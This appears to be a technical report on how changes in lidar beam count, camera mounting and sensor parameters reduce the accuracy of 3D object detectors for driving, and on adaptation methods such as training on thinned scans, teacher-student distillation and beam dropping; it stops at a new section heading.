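# Sensor configuration shift in driving perception: changed lidars, changed camera rigs and detector confidence

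## Sensor configuration and how detectors depend on it

A 3D object detector uses a vehicle's sensor data to locate the cars, pedestrians and other objects around the vehicle, and outputs a box for each with a position, size and heading. Modern detectors are neural networks trained on recordings from particular vehicles, but they often run on vehicles with different sensors. The new vehicle's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may have fewer scan lines or sit lower, and its cameras may have different lenses and mounting positions. A vehicle's sensor configuration is the type, number, position, orientation and optical or scanning properties of its sensors. A configuration shift is a difference between the sensor configuration used to record the training data and the one on which the detector runs.

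*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) describes a real robotaxi and bus in one region of Japan. The robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam lidars around the body to cover blind spots. The bus has 40-beam and 64-beam lidars at the front, the rear and the front corners. It has no main roof lidar, because a single one on its tall, box-shaped body would leave large blind areas along the lower sides and the rear. A detector trained on the taxi's data scored 53.1 on the bus in mean average precision (mAP, an accuracy measure explained below), while the same design trained on the bus's own data scored 62.0, even though the taxi's data had more training frames (about 21,000 against 13,000). For cameras, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) simulated a move from an SUV to a subcompact in *Neural Rendering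 for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*. They lowered six cameras by 50 cm and set them closer together, with the lenses unchanged, and all six detectors they tested lost accuracy.

### How a lidar and a camera form their data

A spinning lidar carries a column of lasers, each at its own fixed angle above or below the horizontal. The column turns, each laser fires many times per revolution, and the travel time of a pulse gives the distance to whatever it hit. One return therefore consists of a range $r$, an azimuth $\phi$ (the direction around the vehicle) and an inclination $\theta$, which together fix a point:

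$$x = r\cos\theta\cos\phi,\quad y = r\cos\theta\sin\phi,\quad z = r\sin\theta$$

Each laser produces one scan line, so the beam count equals the number of lasers. The vertical field of view is the angle between the lowest and highest beams.

How densely a lidar covers an object depends on its vertical field of view and the number of points per beam, as well as its beam count. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei et al., 2022) lists 64 beams over 20 degrees for the main lidar of the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings from Waymo, and 32 beams over 40 degrees for nuScenes, a similar collection from the company nuTonomy. If the beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be about 0.31 degrees apart in Waymo and 1.25 in nuScenes, or 16 cm and 65 cm at 30 m. Roughly nine scan lines would then cross a car 1.5 m high in a Waymo scan and two in a nuScenes scan. Real beams are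 unevenly spaced, so these counts are only approximate. The beam count and the field of view each contribute a factor of two to the fourfold difference in spacing. Each beam also yields more points per scan in Waymo, 2,258 on average compared with 1,084 in nuScenes.

For a camera the standard model is the pinhole. A point at sideways offset $X$, downward offset $Y$ and depth $Z$ in front of the lens lands at the pixel

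$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_u,\quad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_v$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(c_u, c_v)$ is the principal point, where the line of sight straight out of the lens meets the image. These values are the camera's intrinsics. An object of height $H$ spans $fH/Z$ pixels, so the 1.5 m car at 30 m is about 63 pixels tall in nuScenes' front camera ($f$ about 1,250) and about 103 in Waymo's ($f$ about 2,050). Every point along a ray falls on the same pixel, so the image does not contain $Z$ and a detector has to get depth from somewhere else.

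A sensor's position and orientation on the vehicle are its extrinsics. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Waymo dataset, represents them as a 4×4 matrix that converts coordinates from the sensor's frame to the vehicle's. A camera's mounting height matters mostly because it affects the depth of the road seen in each pixel row. If a level camera sits at height $h$ over flat ground, the ground in pixel row $v$ lies at depth $fh/(v - c_v)$. A row 100 pixels below the principal point then shows road 19 m away in nuScenes, where the front camera sits at 1.5 m, and 43 m away in Waymo, where it sits at 2.1 m. Engineers measure the intrinsics and extrinsics and pass them to the detector. Researchers usually call these values "calibration", but this report calls them sensor parameters because "calibration" has another meaning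 for confidence scores.

### From sensor data to boxes

A lidar detector first sorts the points into a grid, whose cells are vertical columns in the widely used PointPillars design and small cubes, or voxels, in SECOND. An encoder turns the points in each occupied cell into a list of numbers, its features. A backbone and a neck combine the features of neighbouring cells at several scales, and a head outputs the boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The lidar measures distance, so the network doesn't have to estimate it. The network learns how objects appear as points in the training lidar's data, including how many points there are, how many lines they form, and the height and side from which the object is seen. Wei and colleagues fed their detectors only the coordinates of the points, so the number of beams was not an explicit input. Tanaka and colleagues argue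 that the encoder responds to point density, the head to object sizes and labelling rules, and the backbone and neck to viewpoint and sensor placement. When they compared the weights of the taxi detector with those of the bus detector, the neck differed most in proportion to its weights. Further training of the backbone and neck alone gave the best result on the bus, 65.6 mAP, but further training of the whole network gave 65.1, so this result only weakly supports such a clear division.

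A monocular detector estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image. One example is FCOS3D, which, as Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *BEVDet*, explain, treats the task as 2D detection and works entirely in the image. It finds an object there and predicts its depth, size and heading, after which the intrinsics convert pixel and depth into a position in space. The depth comes from regularities in the training images: a car so many pixels tall is usually so far away, and so is one whose wheels meet the road in a given row. These regularities hold for one focal length and one camera height, and here the training configuration enters the weights. A network that kept nuScenes' relation between pixel height and depth would put the 103-pixel car from Waymo's camera at 18 m instead of 30 m. (In practice developers shrink images before the network receives them, which shrinks the focal length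 in pixels as well and changes the size of the error.)

A bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector places features on a map of the ground seen from above and finds objects there. In the camera detector BEVDet, an image encoder extracts features from each view. For every pixel, a view transformer scores a series of candidate depths between 1 and 60 m and computes the matching points in space as $K^{-1}(d\,[u,v,1]^T)$, where $K$ is the matrix of intrinsics and $d$ the depth. It uses the extrinsics to convert these points to the vehicle's frame, then pools the features that fall over the same patch of ground. A second encoder and a head find the boxes on the resulting map. On a new vehicle, the detector receives new camera parameters and the projection adjusts exactly, but the depth scores don't, because the network learned them from the training cameras. BEVFormer projects in the opposite direction.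 It starts from fixed positions on the map, uses the camera parameters to find where each would appear in the images, and samples features there. PETR, a multi-camera detector without a ground map, attaches 3D position codes to the image features and lets a set of candidate objects draw on them. All these networks also learn to merge several views, and *CoIn3D* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of cameras and the overlap between their images affect what a network learns.

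### How accuracy is scored

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. One measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. If the predicted box for a car 4 m long and 2 m wide has the right size and heading but sits 80 cm too far forward, the two boxes share 6.4 m² seen from above and together cover 9.6 m². The IoU is 0.67, below the threshold of 0.7 that Wei and colleagues apply to cars. The nuScenes benchmark instead uses the distance between box centres on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and the same box passes three of the four. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, chose distance partly because a small position error can reduce a pedestrian's IoU to zero, which makes camera detectors hard to compare. Accuracy figures from the two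 rules are not comparable.

Average precision (AP) combines the results at all score thresholds. One ranks the boxes by confidence score and works down the list, noting at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$AP = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\,dr$$

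Suppose a scene holds three cars and the detector reports four boxes, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the boxes at 0.9 and 0.6 are correct. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one car and 2/3 when it has found two. It never finds the third, so average precision (AP) is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 0.56. Halving every score would leave the ranking, and therefore AP, unchanged. AP therefore does not measure confidence calibration, which is how closely scores match the share of boxes that are correct, such as whether 90% of boxes scored 0.9 are correct.

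The mean over classes is mAP; nuScenes averages over its four distance thresholds as well. Some papers print it on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100. Studies of camera configurations often add NDS\*, a reduced form of the nuScenes detection score:

$$NDS^* = \tfrac{1}{6}\Big[3\,mAP + \sum_{e}\big(1 - \min(1, e)\big)\Big]$$

The sum is over the mean errors in position (in metres), size and heading, which are calculated only from boxes that match a real object. The score can therefore be misleadingly high for a detector that has failed. When Kuang and colleagues ran a detector trained on nuScenes on Waymo without any adaptation (direct transfer), its mAP was 0.040 and its position, size and heading errors were 1.303, 0.265 and 0.790. NDS\* comes to (0.120 + 0 + 0.735 + 0.210)/6, or 0.178. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the size and heading of the few cars the detector found,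 so mAP is the safer measure after a severe shift.

### The sensors behind the common datasets

Most measurements of configuration shift draw on four public datasets: nuScenes, Waymo, the older German dataset KITTI, and one that Lyft released in 2019. The lidar figures below come from Wei and colleagues, who did not use the Lyft dataset, and the camera geometry comes from Kuang and colleagues, who did not use KITTI. Dashes mark the missing values.

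| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in | Karlsruhe | Boston, Singapore | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Palo Alto |
| Main lidar | 64 beams | 32 beams | 64 beams | – |
| Vertical field of view | −23.6° to 3.2° | −30° to 10° | −17.6° to 2.4° | – |
| Mean points per beam | 1,863 | 1,084 | 2,258 | – |
| Cameras | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Front image size (pixels) | – | 1600×900 | 1920×1280 | 1224×1024 or 1920×1080 |
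| Focal length (pixels) | – | 1,250 (rear 800) | 2,050 | 880 or 1,100 |
| Horizontal field of view | – | 65° (rear 90°) | 50° | 70° or 80° |
| Camera height | – | about 1.5 m | 2.1 m | about 1.7 m |

Lyft has two values in several rows because two fleets with different cameras recorded it, so a configuration shift can go unnoticed within a single dataset. Waymo has one main lidar and four short-range ones. It has no rear camera, and its five camera views span about 230 degrees, whereas those of nuScenes cover the full circle. Published figures do not always agree. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues give nominal fields of view of 70 degrees for the front and side cameras and 110 degrees for the rear one, which are wider than the values Kuang and colleagues computed from the intrinsics.

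### What counts as a configuration shift

Definitions of configuration shift vary. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition with a track on lidar placement, includes differences in calibration as well as in mounting position, orientation and hardware. A narrower definition is more useful because different causes need different fixes. In a configuration shift, the sensors work as intended and the detector may have the correct calibration parameters for them, but its weights were trained on data from a different configuration. Wrongly measured parameters are a separate problem that can occur even on the vehicle that supplied the training data, and measuring them again fixes it. Weather and sensor faults degrade the data from a given configuration. A change of country or traffic alters what the sensors observe, such as the typical size of a car, and would cause problems for the detector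 even if the hardware were identical.

Some cases are hard to classify. If every other beam of a 64-beam lidar fails, the cause is a fault, but the detector receives what a 32-beam lidar with the same field of view would deliver. Wei and colleagues made their low-beam test data in a similar way, by deleting beams from KITTI scans. A lasting loss of beams is therefore best treated as a configuration shift caused by a fault. Results from evenly thinned scans apply to it, though less well if a block of neighbouring beams fails and leaves a wide gap. Heavy rain can also thin out lidar returns, but only temporarily, and the configuration does not change.

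A camera knocked two degrees sideways points in a new direction, which is a small configuration shift, but its stored extrinsics are still those of the old direction. A BEV detector that relies on those extrinsics will misplace an object 30 m away by about a metre. Recalibrating the camera removes this error, and any remaining loss in performance comes from the configuration shift itself. A software update that crops or resizes the images can also cause a shift, because it changes the principal point or the focal length in pixels.

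### Why tests across datasets mix several changes

The easiest way to study a new configuration is to train a detector on one public dataset and test it on another, but between KITTI and nuScenes the country, cars, weather and labelling change along with the lidar. KITTI has labels only for objects in the front camera's view, while nuScenes has labels for objects all around the vehicle. The categories also differ, and for most of their tests Kuang and colleagues had to merge nuScenes' trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles into "car" to make the comparison.

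Because datasets differ in several ways at once, researchers have blamed different factors for poor transfer between them. Earlier work named car size as the main obstacle, whereas Wei and colleagues name point density. Their results suggest that the main obstacle depends on the pair of datasets. With the PointPillars detector, correcting for car size raised bird's-eye-view AP (at an IoU of 0.7) only from 27.8 to 28.3 between Waymo and nuScenes, but from 7.9 to 15.0 between KITTI and nuScenes.

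Tests that hold the surroundings fixed isolate the effect of the sensors better, but they are less realistic. Deleting beams from a scan keeps every car in place but cannot reproduce another lidar's field of view or mounting position. Tanaka and colleagues kept the region and the labelling rules constant on real roads, though their two vehicles did not record the same frames. Embacher and colleagues found no public dataset in which two complete camera rigs record the same scenes from different heights, so they used a simulator, where both rigs could share one vehicle. Kuang and colleagues re-rendered nuScenes scenes as Waymo's cameras would have captured them. Direct transfer to these images gave an mAP of 0.126, or 29 per cent of what a detector trained for that configuration reached, which shows that a change in camera geometry alone can make a detector lose most of its accuracy. On the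 real Waymo data, the share was 7 per cent. The gap between the two shares only roughly measures the effect of the datasets' other differences, since the rendered test used synthetic images for both training and testing.

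## Lidar beam count and point density

A lidar with fewer beams draws fewer lines across each object. For an object of height $h$ at distance $r$, and a lidar whose $B$ beams are evenly spaced over a vertical field of view $V$ (in radians), the number of lines is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{h}{r}\cdot\frac{B-1}{V}$$

The earlier example car, 1.5 m tall and 30 m away, spans about 2.9 degrees vertically. KITTI's 64 beams are about 0.43 degrees apart, so about 6.7 lines cross the car, compared with 2.2 in nuScenes. Based on the average points per beam in each dataset, the back of a car 1.8 m wide would receive about 120 points in KITTI and 23 in nuScenes. The count falls with the square of the distance because the lines and the points along each line both spread out, so at 60 m the same car would receive about six points in nuScenes. The results below cover the effect on accuracy, not on confidence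 scores.

Wei and colleagues combine the beam count and the field of view in a single measure, the equivalent beam count. The target lidar has $B_t/V_t$ beams per degree. A lidar with the training lidar's field of view $V_s$ would have the same density if its number of beams were

$$B_t' = \frac{V_s}{V_t}\,B_t$$

The nuScenes lidar spreads 32 beams over a vertical field of view of 40 degrees. Waymo's lidar covers 20 degrees, so the equivalent beam count is 20/40 × 32, or 16, a quarter of Waymo's 64. KITTI's lidar covers 26.8 degrees, so the equivalent there is about 21. Among thinned Waymo scans, the closest match to nuScenes is the one Wei and colleagues label 16\*, which has 16 beams and half the points per beam.

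### Information loss and mismatch

A detector that moves to a sparser lidar loses accuracy for two separate reasons. Fewer points carry less information about an object, and no amount of training puts that information back. The detector's weights also suit the density of the training scans, and training on sparser scans can correct this mismatch. If $A_{s\to t}$ is the AP of a detector trained on $s$ beams and tested on $t$, the total loss from 64 to 16 beams splits into

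$$A_{64\to64}-A_{64\to16}=\underbrace{(A_{64\to64}-A_{16\to16})}_{\text{information loss}}+\underbrace{(A_{16\to16}-A_{64\to16})}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

Thinning KITTI scans lets researchers estimate these terms, because the cars, roads and labels stay the same. Wei and colleagues ran this test with PointPillars. Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues repeated it with nine detectors in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024), and also trained detectors on the thinned scans. The table gives 3D AP for cars. The PointPillars row comes from Wei and colleagues and uses KITTI's "moderate" difficulty, which limits how much of a car may be hidden or cut off. The other rows come from Eskandar and colleagues.

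| Detector | Trained on 64, tested on 32 | Trained and tested on 32 | Trained on 64, tested on 16 | Trained and tested on 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 65.9 | 67.0 | 47.5 | 57.8 |
| SECOND | 73.5 | 76.6 | 50.7 | 68.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 77.6 | 81.5 | 54.1 | 72.7 |
| VOTR-TSD | 76.3 | 82.5 | 55.6 | 73.8 |

Scores can be compared reliably only within a row, because the two groups trained their detectors differently. Eskandar and colleagues, for example, got 53.2 from their own PointPillars on 16 beams. Mismatch lowers scores by 1 to 6 points at 32 beams and by 10 to 19 at 16. From 32 to 16 beams, the directly transferred detectors lose 18 to 24 points. Detectors trained on the matching density lose 8 to 9 points over the same step, a surprisingly similar loss across all four designs. Information loss therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the transferred detectors' drop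 from 32 to 16 beams, and mismatch for the rest.

The loss from 64 to 32 beams is harder to divide between mismatch and sparser data. Wei and colleagues do not report PointPillars' score on complete 64-beam scans, and Eskandar and colleagues show their 64-beam scores only in a chart. The split also depends on the class. On 16 beams, PV-RCNN's pedestrian AP was 27.1 after direct transfer and 53.1 after training on 16 beams, slightly above the 51.8 it reached when trained and tested on 32. On these figures, mismatch caused nearly all of the pedestrian loss, but the scores are noisy because KITTI has far fewer pedestrians than cars.

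A detector trained only on thinned scans does not get the best possible results from sparse data, so the estimates of information loss are, if anything, too high. The direction of the change also matters, and with thinned data, moving to denser scans does little harm. When Eskandar and colleagues trained detectors on 16-beam scans and tested them on 64-beam scans, every detector scored higher than it had on 16-beam scans, and most came close to a detector trained on 64 beams.

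### Matching the training data to the new lidar

LiDAR Distillation (Wei et al., 2022) trains the detector on scans reduced to the target lidar's density. Deleting a beam requires knowing which points belong to it, and many datasets don't record this. The method therefore computes each point's inclination and groups the values with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, using one cluster per beam. Dividing the field of view into equal steps would assign some points to the wrong beam and leave short broken lines, because real beam angles are noisy and not quite even. The method then deletes beams until the scan reaches the equivalent beam count. If the target's beams carry fewer points, it also sorts each beam's points by azimuth and keeps points at regular intervals.

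A teacher-student step then tries to save some of what the full scans contain. The teacher is a detector trained on the full scans, with its weights frozen. The student has the same architecture, starts from the teacher's weights and receives the thinned version of each scan. Training minimises

$$L = L_{gt} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_j \lVert b^{ij}_{\text{teacher}}-b^{ij}_{\text{student}}\rVert_2$$

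where $L_{gt}$ is the ordinary detection loss against the labels and $b^{ij}$ stands for the bird's-eye-view features in region $j$ of scan $i$. The regions are places where the teacher proposes that an object might be, so they include some background. In effect the student learns to produce, from 32 beams, features close to those the teacher gets from 64. For a 16-beam target the 32-beam student becomes the teacher of a 16-beam student. Working in stages like this gained about one point over using the 64-beam teacher directly (59.9 against 58.8). Only the last student runs on the vehicle, so the method adds no computation there.

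The table below gives PointPillars results on KITTI, again as moderate 3D AP for cars. The third column is for ST3D, an adaptation method discussed later.

| Test scans | Direct transfer | ST3D | Thinned training scans | Thinned scans and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 57.6 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| 32\* (half the points per beam) | 57.8 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 42.4 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
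| 16\* (half the points per beam) | 38.8 | 37.0 | 51.2 | 55.2 |

Thinning accounts for most of the gain when the change is large, and the teacher accounts for most of it when the change is small. In the middle two rows, 32\* and 16 keep the same share of the original points, about a quarter, but direct transfer scored 10 points higher with 32 sparse lines than with 16 full ones. The gap was still 7 points with the complete method. The total number of points is therefore a poor summary of a lidar, and vertical coverage matters more than horizontal, at least within this range.

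Wei and colleagues trained a version of SECOND on Waymo data, which they thinned in steps, and tested it on nuScenes. As the training data went from 64 beams to 32, 16 and 16\*, 3D AP on nuScenes rose from 17.2 to 20.7, 21.5 and 22.9, while AP on Waymo fell from 54.0 to 51.2, 43.4 and 40.0. It is unclear whether the Waymo test scans were thinned too, so the fall can't be attributed purely to information loss. A detector tuned to the sparser lidar thus performs worse on the original one, and a fleet with both would need two sets of weights or a compromise.

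This closed only part of the real gap. Eskandar and colleagues got 30.3 when they trained SECOND on nuScenes itself, so the gain from 17.2 to 22.9 closed a little over two fifths of the gap. PV-RCNN rose from 21.5 to 25.6, compared with 37.9 when trained on nuScenes, which closed about a quarter. The remaining gap includes the effects of different cities and labelling rules as well as field of view and scan pattern. A matched starting point is still useful in practice. Wei and colleagues took PointPillars after the Waymo adaptation and trained it further on 5 per cent of the nuScenes labels. It reached 26.6, higher than the same network trained from scratch on all the labels.

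One could also leave the detector unchanged and make the target's scans denser. Wei and colleagues converted 32-beam KITTI scans to range images, in which each row is a beam and each pixel holds a distance, and filled in the missing rows. Simple interpolation gave 54.6 and a small super-resolution network 62.6, both worse than the 65.9 of direct transfer. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy points that distort the shapes of objects. For example, if one beam hits the roof of a car at 20 m and the next passes over it to a wall at 40 m, averaging the two distances creates a point at 30 m, where there is nothing.

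Combining several real scans adds points without that error. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) does this for segmentation, the task of labelling every point, with mixed results. Accumulation gave nuScenes about 3.5 times as many labelled points, but transfer to or from KITTI got slightly worse, and a rival method that also alters the input point cloud did better overall.

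ST3D is a self-training method that runs the detector on unlabelled scans from the new lidar, then trains it on the confident boxes as if they were labels. It raised 3D AP from 17.2 to 20.2 in transfer from Waymo to nuScenes, but on thinned KITTI it lowered accuracy at every density Wei and colleagues tried. They attribute the loss to the difference in density, which they say does not suit self-training, but they do not trace the mechanism. One plausible explanation is that a mismatched detector overlooks many objects and is then trained to treat them as background. Eskandar and colleagues did find that detectors miss more objects as beams are removed, but their results for ST3D with SECOND are mixed. It scored lower than direct transfer on 32 beams (61.9 against 73.5) and slightly higher on 16 (52.2 against 50.7). Reducing the density difference before self-training did help on nuScenes,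 where starting from a model trained on thinned scans raised ST3D's 3D AP from 20.2 to 24.5.

Randomly dropping beams during training gives much of the benefit of LiDAR Distillation without a teacher. Eskandar and colleagues halved the beams in a random 30 per cent of the training scans, quartered them in another 20 per cent and left the rest complete. SECOND trained this way scored 75.4 on 32 beams and 65.3 on 16, compared with 74.3 and 65.1 for LiDAR Distillation. The same network covers all three densities, which is an advantage for a mixed fleet. Beam dropping did somewhat worse than LiDAR Distillation from Waymo to nuScenes (20.9 against 22.9). The KITTI results also overstate the technique's benefit, as Eskandar and colleagues acknowledge, because the training scans lose their beams in the same way as the test scans. PV-RCNN trained with beam dropping came within about one point of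 matched training on 16-beam KITTI, but on nuScenes it improved only from 20.4 to 24.0, while a detector trained on nuScenes scored 37.9.

In the same study, the common practice of pasting objects from other scans into each training scene cut PV-RCNN's pedestrian AP on 16 beams from 27.1 to 14.5. The pasted objects have the training lidar's density. With fewer beams, more of the voxels, or small boxes, in a vertical stack contain no points, and the detector drops empty voxels. Raising the voxel height from 6.25 cm to 12.5 cm leaves fewer of them empty. On 16 beams, this added 3 to 7 points of mAP for the three detectors tested, with little loss on 64.

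More recent methods try to make the detector less dependent on density. *Improving Generalization Ability for 3D Object Detection by Learning Sparsity-invariant Features* (2025) combines density augmentation with a step that aligns the features of differently thinned scans. *GBlobs* (2025) encodes the local shape of the point cloud, on the grounds that each lidar's sampling pattern biases a detector towards its training data.

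Where labels exist for both lidars, the simplest remedy is to train on both. Tanaka and colleagues did this for the robotaxi and bus described earlier, and mAP rose from 58.6 to 63.3 on the taxi and from 62.0 to 64.5 on the bus, before any further tuning. However, they also cite an earlier experiment in which one detector trained on KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo and a Chinese dataset together did worse on each than a detector trained on that dataset alone. Unlike the four public datasets, the taxi and bus data share a region and labelling rules, which suggests that differences in labels and surroundings reduced the earlier detector's performance more than the mix of lidars did.

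### Which detector designs held up

Eskandar and colleagues conclude that detectors with a transformer backbone and features from individual points are the most robust, based on an average over six tests that include changes of country and weather. The order is different on the thinned KITTI scans alone. At 16 beams, Voxel R-CNN (36.0) and PV-RCNN (35.9), both with convolutional backbones, have the highest average scores across cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Two transformer designs follow at about 34, then PointRCNN, which works on raw points without voxels, at 32.5. SECOND and PointPillars score about 28. Unlike these two, the five better detectors have a second stage that refines each proposed box using the data inside it.

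The output head seems to matter more than the backbone. PV-RCNN normally starts from anchors, boxes of preset size that the network adjusts. A variant that looks for object centres instead scored 23.9, twelve points lower, with the rest of the network essentially unchanged. CenterPoint, which also looks for centres, scored 27.4. These two centre-based detectors were the best at finding pedestrians in rain, so a design that is robust in one kind of test may be fragile in another.

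These are scores on thinned scans, not losses relative to 64 beams, so part of the lead reflects better detectors. No design came close to solving the problem. For cars, eight of the nine detectors scored between 51 and 56 on 16 beams, and all nine lost at least 17 points between 32 beams and 16.

*An Investigation of Beam Density on LiDAR Object Detection Performance* (Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger, 2025) tested six detectors across datasets with different lidars. Voxel detectors found objects reliably but located them imprecisely, while a detector working on raw points located them well. A successor of PV-RCNN, which combines voxels and raw points in two stages, transferred best.

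### Effective beam count

The equivalent beam count assumes that beams are evenly spaced. *See Eye to Eye* (2021) reports that the nuScenes lidar's beams are evenly spaced, about 1.25 degrees apart. But newer lidars often have beams concentrated around the horizon, where distant traffic appears. On those lidars, neither the nominal nor the equivalent count reflects how many beams hit a car.

Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, compared four real roadside lidars with 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams. They mounted each in turn on the same 1.5 m bracket beside a straight campus road and drove a car, an SUV, an e-bike and a bicycle past it at 10 km/h. They also measured the angle of every beam. The 80-beam and 128-beam lidars each have 77 beams below the horizon, at angles that differ by at most 0.07 degrees. The 48 extra beams of the 128-beam model all point above the horizon, where the only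 road traffic they can reach from this height is the nearest vehicles.

The effective beam count is the number of beams whose measured angles fall within the vertical angle that an object spans. For a car, the 80-beam and 128-beam lidars both have an effective beam count of 43 at 20 m, 21 at 40 m and 10 at 80 m. If the 80 beams were spread evenly over the same field of view, the counts would be 14, 7 and 4. The uneven spacing therefore accounts for two thirds of the 80-beam lidar's effective beams at 20 m.

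Scaled to the 128-beam lidar's field of view, the 80-beam model has about 127 equivalent beams, so the equivalent beam count correctly treats the two as equals. The formula fails for the 32-beam model, whose beams are evenly spaced. That lidar has about 41 equivalent beams, a third of the 128-beam model's count, but only about four of its beams cross a car at 20 m, compared with 43 for the 128-beam model. Thinning training data by the formula would leave about three times as many lines on each car as the 32-beam lidar produces.

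Detection followed the effective count fairly closely. The table shows CenterPoint's results for cars 20 to 40 m away. Recall is the share of annotated cars with a predicted centre within 2 m, and IoU is the average over the cars found.

| Lidar | Beams below the horizon | Recall (%) | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 beams | 8 | 17.3 | 42.4 |
| 32 beams | 17 | 79.1 | 69.5 |
| 80 beams | 77 | 89.8 | 81.2 |
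| 128 beams | 77 | 89.5 | 85.3 |

The 80-beam and 128-beam lidars are similar but not identical. At 60 to 80 m, the network using the 128-beam lidar detected 98.9 per cent of cars, compared with 89.5 per cent for the network using the 80-beam lidar. The lidars' downward beams can't explain this difference, but chance differences between the separately trained networks might.

Cui and colleagues fitted a weighted regression over 47 combinations of lidar, object class and distance band, controlling for class and distance. Each additional effective beam was associated with an increase in mean IoU of 0.18 percentage points for CenterPoint and 0.28 for SECOND, and with a slightly smaller position error. For cars within 20 m, the effective beam count ranges from 4.5 on the 16-beam lidar to 67.5 on the 80-beam one, which implies a difference in mean IoU of 11 percentage points for CenterPoint and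 18 for SECOND. The association with recall was not statistically significant for either detector, partly because both detectors found nearly every object at most distances with the denser lidars.

Cui and colleagues trained a separate detector for each lidar, so their results reflect information loss without any mismatch between training and test sensors. However, the benchmark distorts the comparison by dropping every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target. This removes the hardest cases for the sparse lidars, which makes them look better than they are. It also leaves the 16-beam lidar with only 1,145 frames for training and testing combined, compared with 3,964 for the 80-beam lidar, which makes the 16-beam lidar look worse. The effective count also holds for only one geometry, since a higher mounting can move nearby objects out of the dense band of beams.

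### Real lidars side by side

Most of the losses reported so far come from deleting beams in software, which preserves the training lidar's field of view, beam angles and horizontal resolution. It also preserves the intensity values (the strength of each return), which many detectors use. Switching to a different lidar can change all of these at once. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023) varies most of them by simulating six lidar types in the same scenes, but real hardware is the better test.

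For *CMD*, a 2024 dataset, Deng, Ye and colleagues mounted a 128-beam lidar, a 32-beam lidar and a solid-state lidar (a compact type that sweeps its beam in a zigzag and has no spinning column) on one bracket. They synchronised the sensors to within a millisecond and annotated the same objects for all of them. On the 32-beam lidar's data, a detector trained on that lidar scored 26.5 mAP, while detectors transferred directly from either of the other lidars scored no more than 14. Accuracy was lower by roughly half or more, with the scene, vehicle and labels held constant.

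Moving from a sparser lidar to a denser one caused almost no loss in accuracy on thinned KITTI, but a large loss between real sensors. A detector trained on the 32-beam lidar scored at most 13 on the 128-beam lidar, compared with 26.4 for training on the 128-beam lidar's own data. Density alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because the two real lidars are closer in density than the 16- and 64-beam versions of KITTI. The 32-beam lidar spreads its beams over 31 degrees and the 128-beam lidar over 45, so the 32 beams are spaced as closely as 46 beams would be over 45 degrees. Each of the 32 beams also takes twice as many measurements per turn as a beam of the 128-beam lidar.

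Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in density, intensity and the shape that each scan pattern gives to objects, and their adaptation method addresses all three. To adjust density, it removes points mainly at close range, because distant objects have few to begin with. It keeps a point on a beam with no counterpart in the other lidar with probability $1-e^{-d/35}$ at distance $d$ in metres, which is 25 per cent at 10 m and 86 per cent at 70 m. It also rescales intensities to similar distributions and mixes in boxes detected on the new lidar. The complete method reached 15 to 19 mAP across the six possible transfers, well below the 26 to 30 achieved by training on each sensor's own data. Peng, Zhu and Ma (2022), in *CL3D*, had already argued that spinning and solid-state lidars differ as much in the arrangement of their points as in density, and that deleting beams cannot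 reproduce the difference in arrangement.

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger dispute the advice to thin dense training scans to match a sparser target lidar. They used three real datasets: one from a truck and the European public dataset ZOD, both recorded with 128-beam lidars, and one from a car with a 32-beam lidar. When they tested on ZOD scans thinned to 32 beams, training on dense scans scored 3.0 percentage points lower than training on thinned ones. When they tested on the real 32-beam car, training on dense scans scored 3.9 points higher. Halving 128 beams to 64 at test time lowered the score by only 0.3 points. They conclude that dense training data is preferable whatever the target's density, and note that this contradicts earlier work, including a comparison of real 32-beam and 64-beam lidars by Richter and colleagues.

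The finding also contradicts Wei and colleagues, who reported that thinning Waymo data raised accuracy on nuScenes. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.4, which accepts the imprecise boxes that sparse data tends to produce, whereas Wei and colleagues required 0.7. The 32-beam dataset also lacks labels for many distant cars with few points, where density should matter most. And 64 beams may be enough for most cars, so robustness between 128 and 64 beams need not extend to 16. Whether to thin therefore depends on the pair of lidars and on how precisely the vehicle must place its boxes, though none of this makes the finding wrong.

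Deleting beams is still an easy and useful check for developers. A detector that fails on thinned scans from its original lidar will very likely fail on a sparser lidar. Passing is weak evidence that it will work, because the test omits most of the differences between the sensors on Deng and colleagues' bracket. The results also don't settle how to train for the new vehicle. That requires at least some labelled scans from the actual lidar, but perhaps not many, since the experiments with 5 per cent of nuScenes' labels went well.

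## Lidar mounting height and placement

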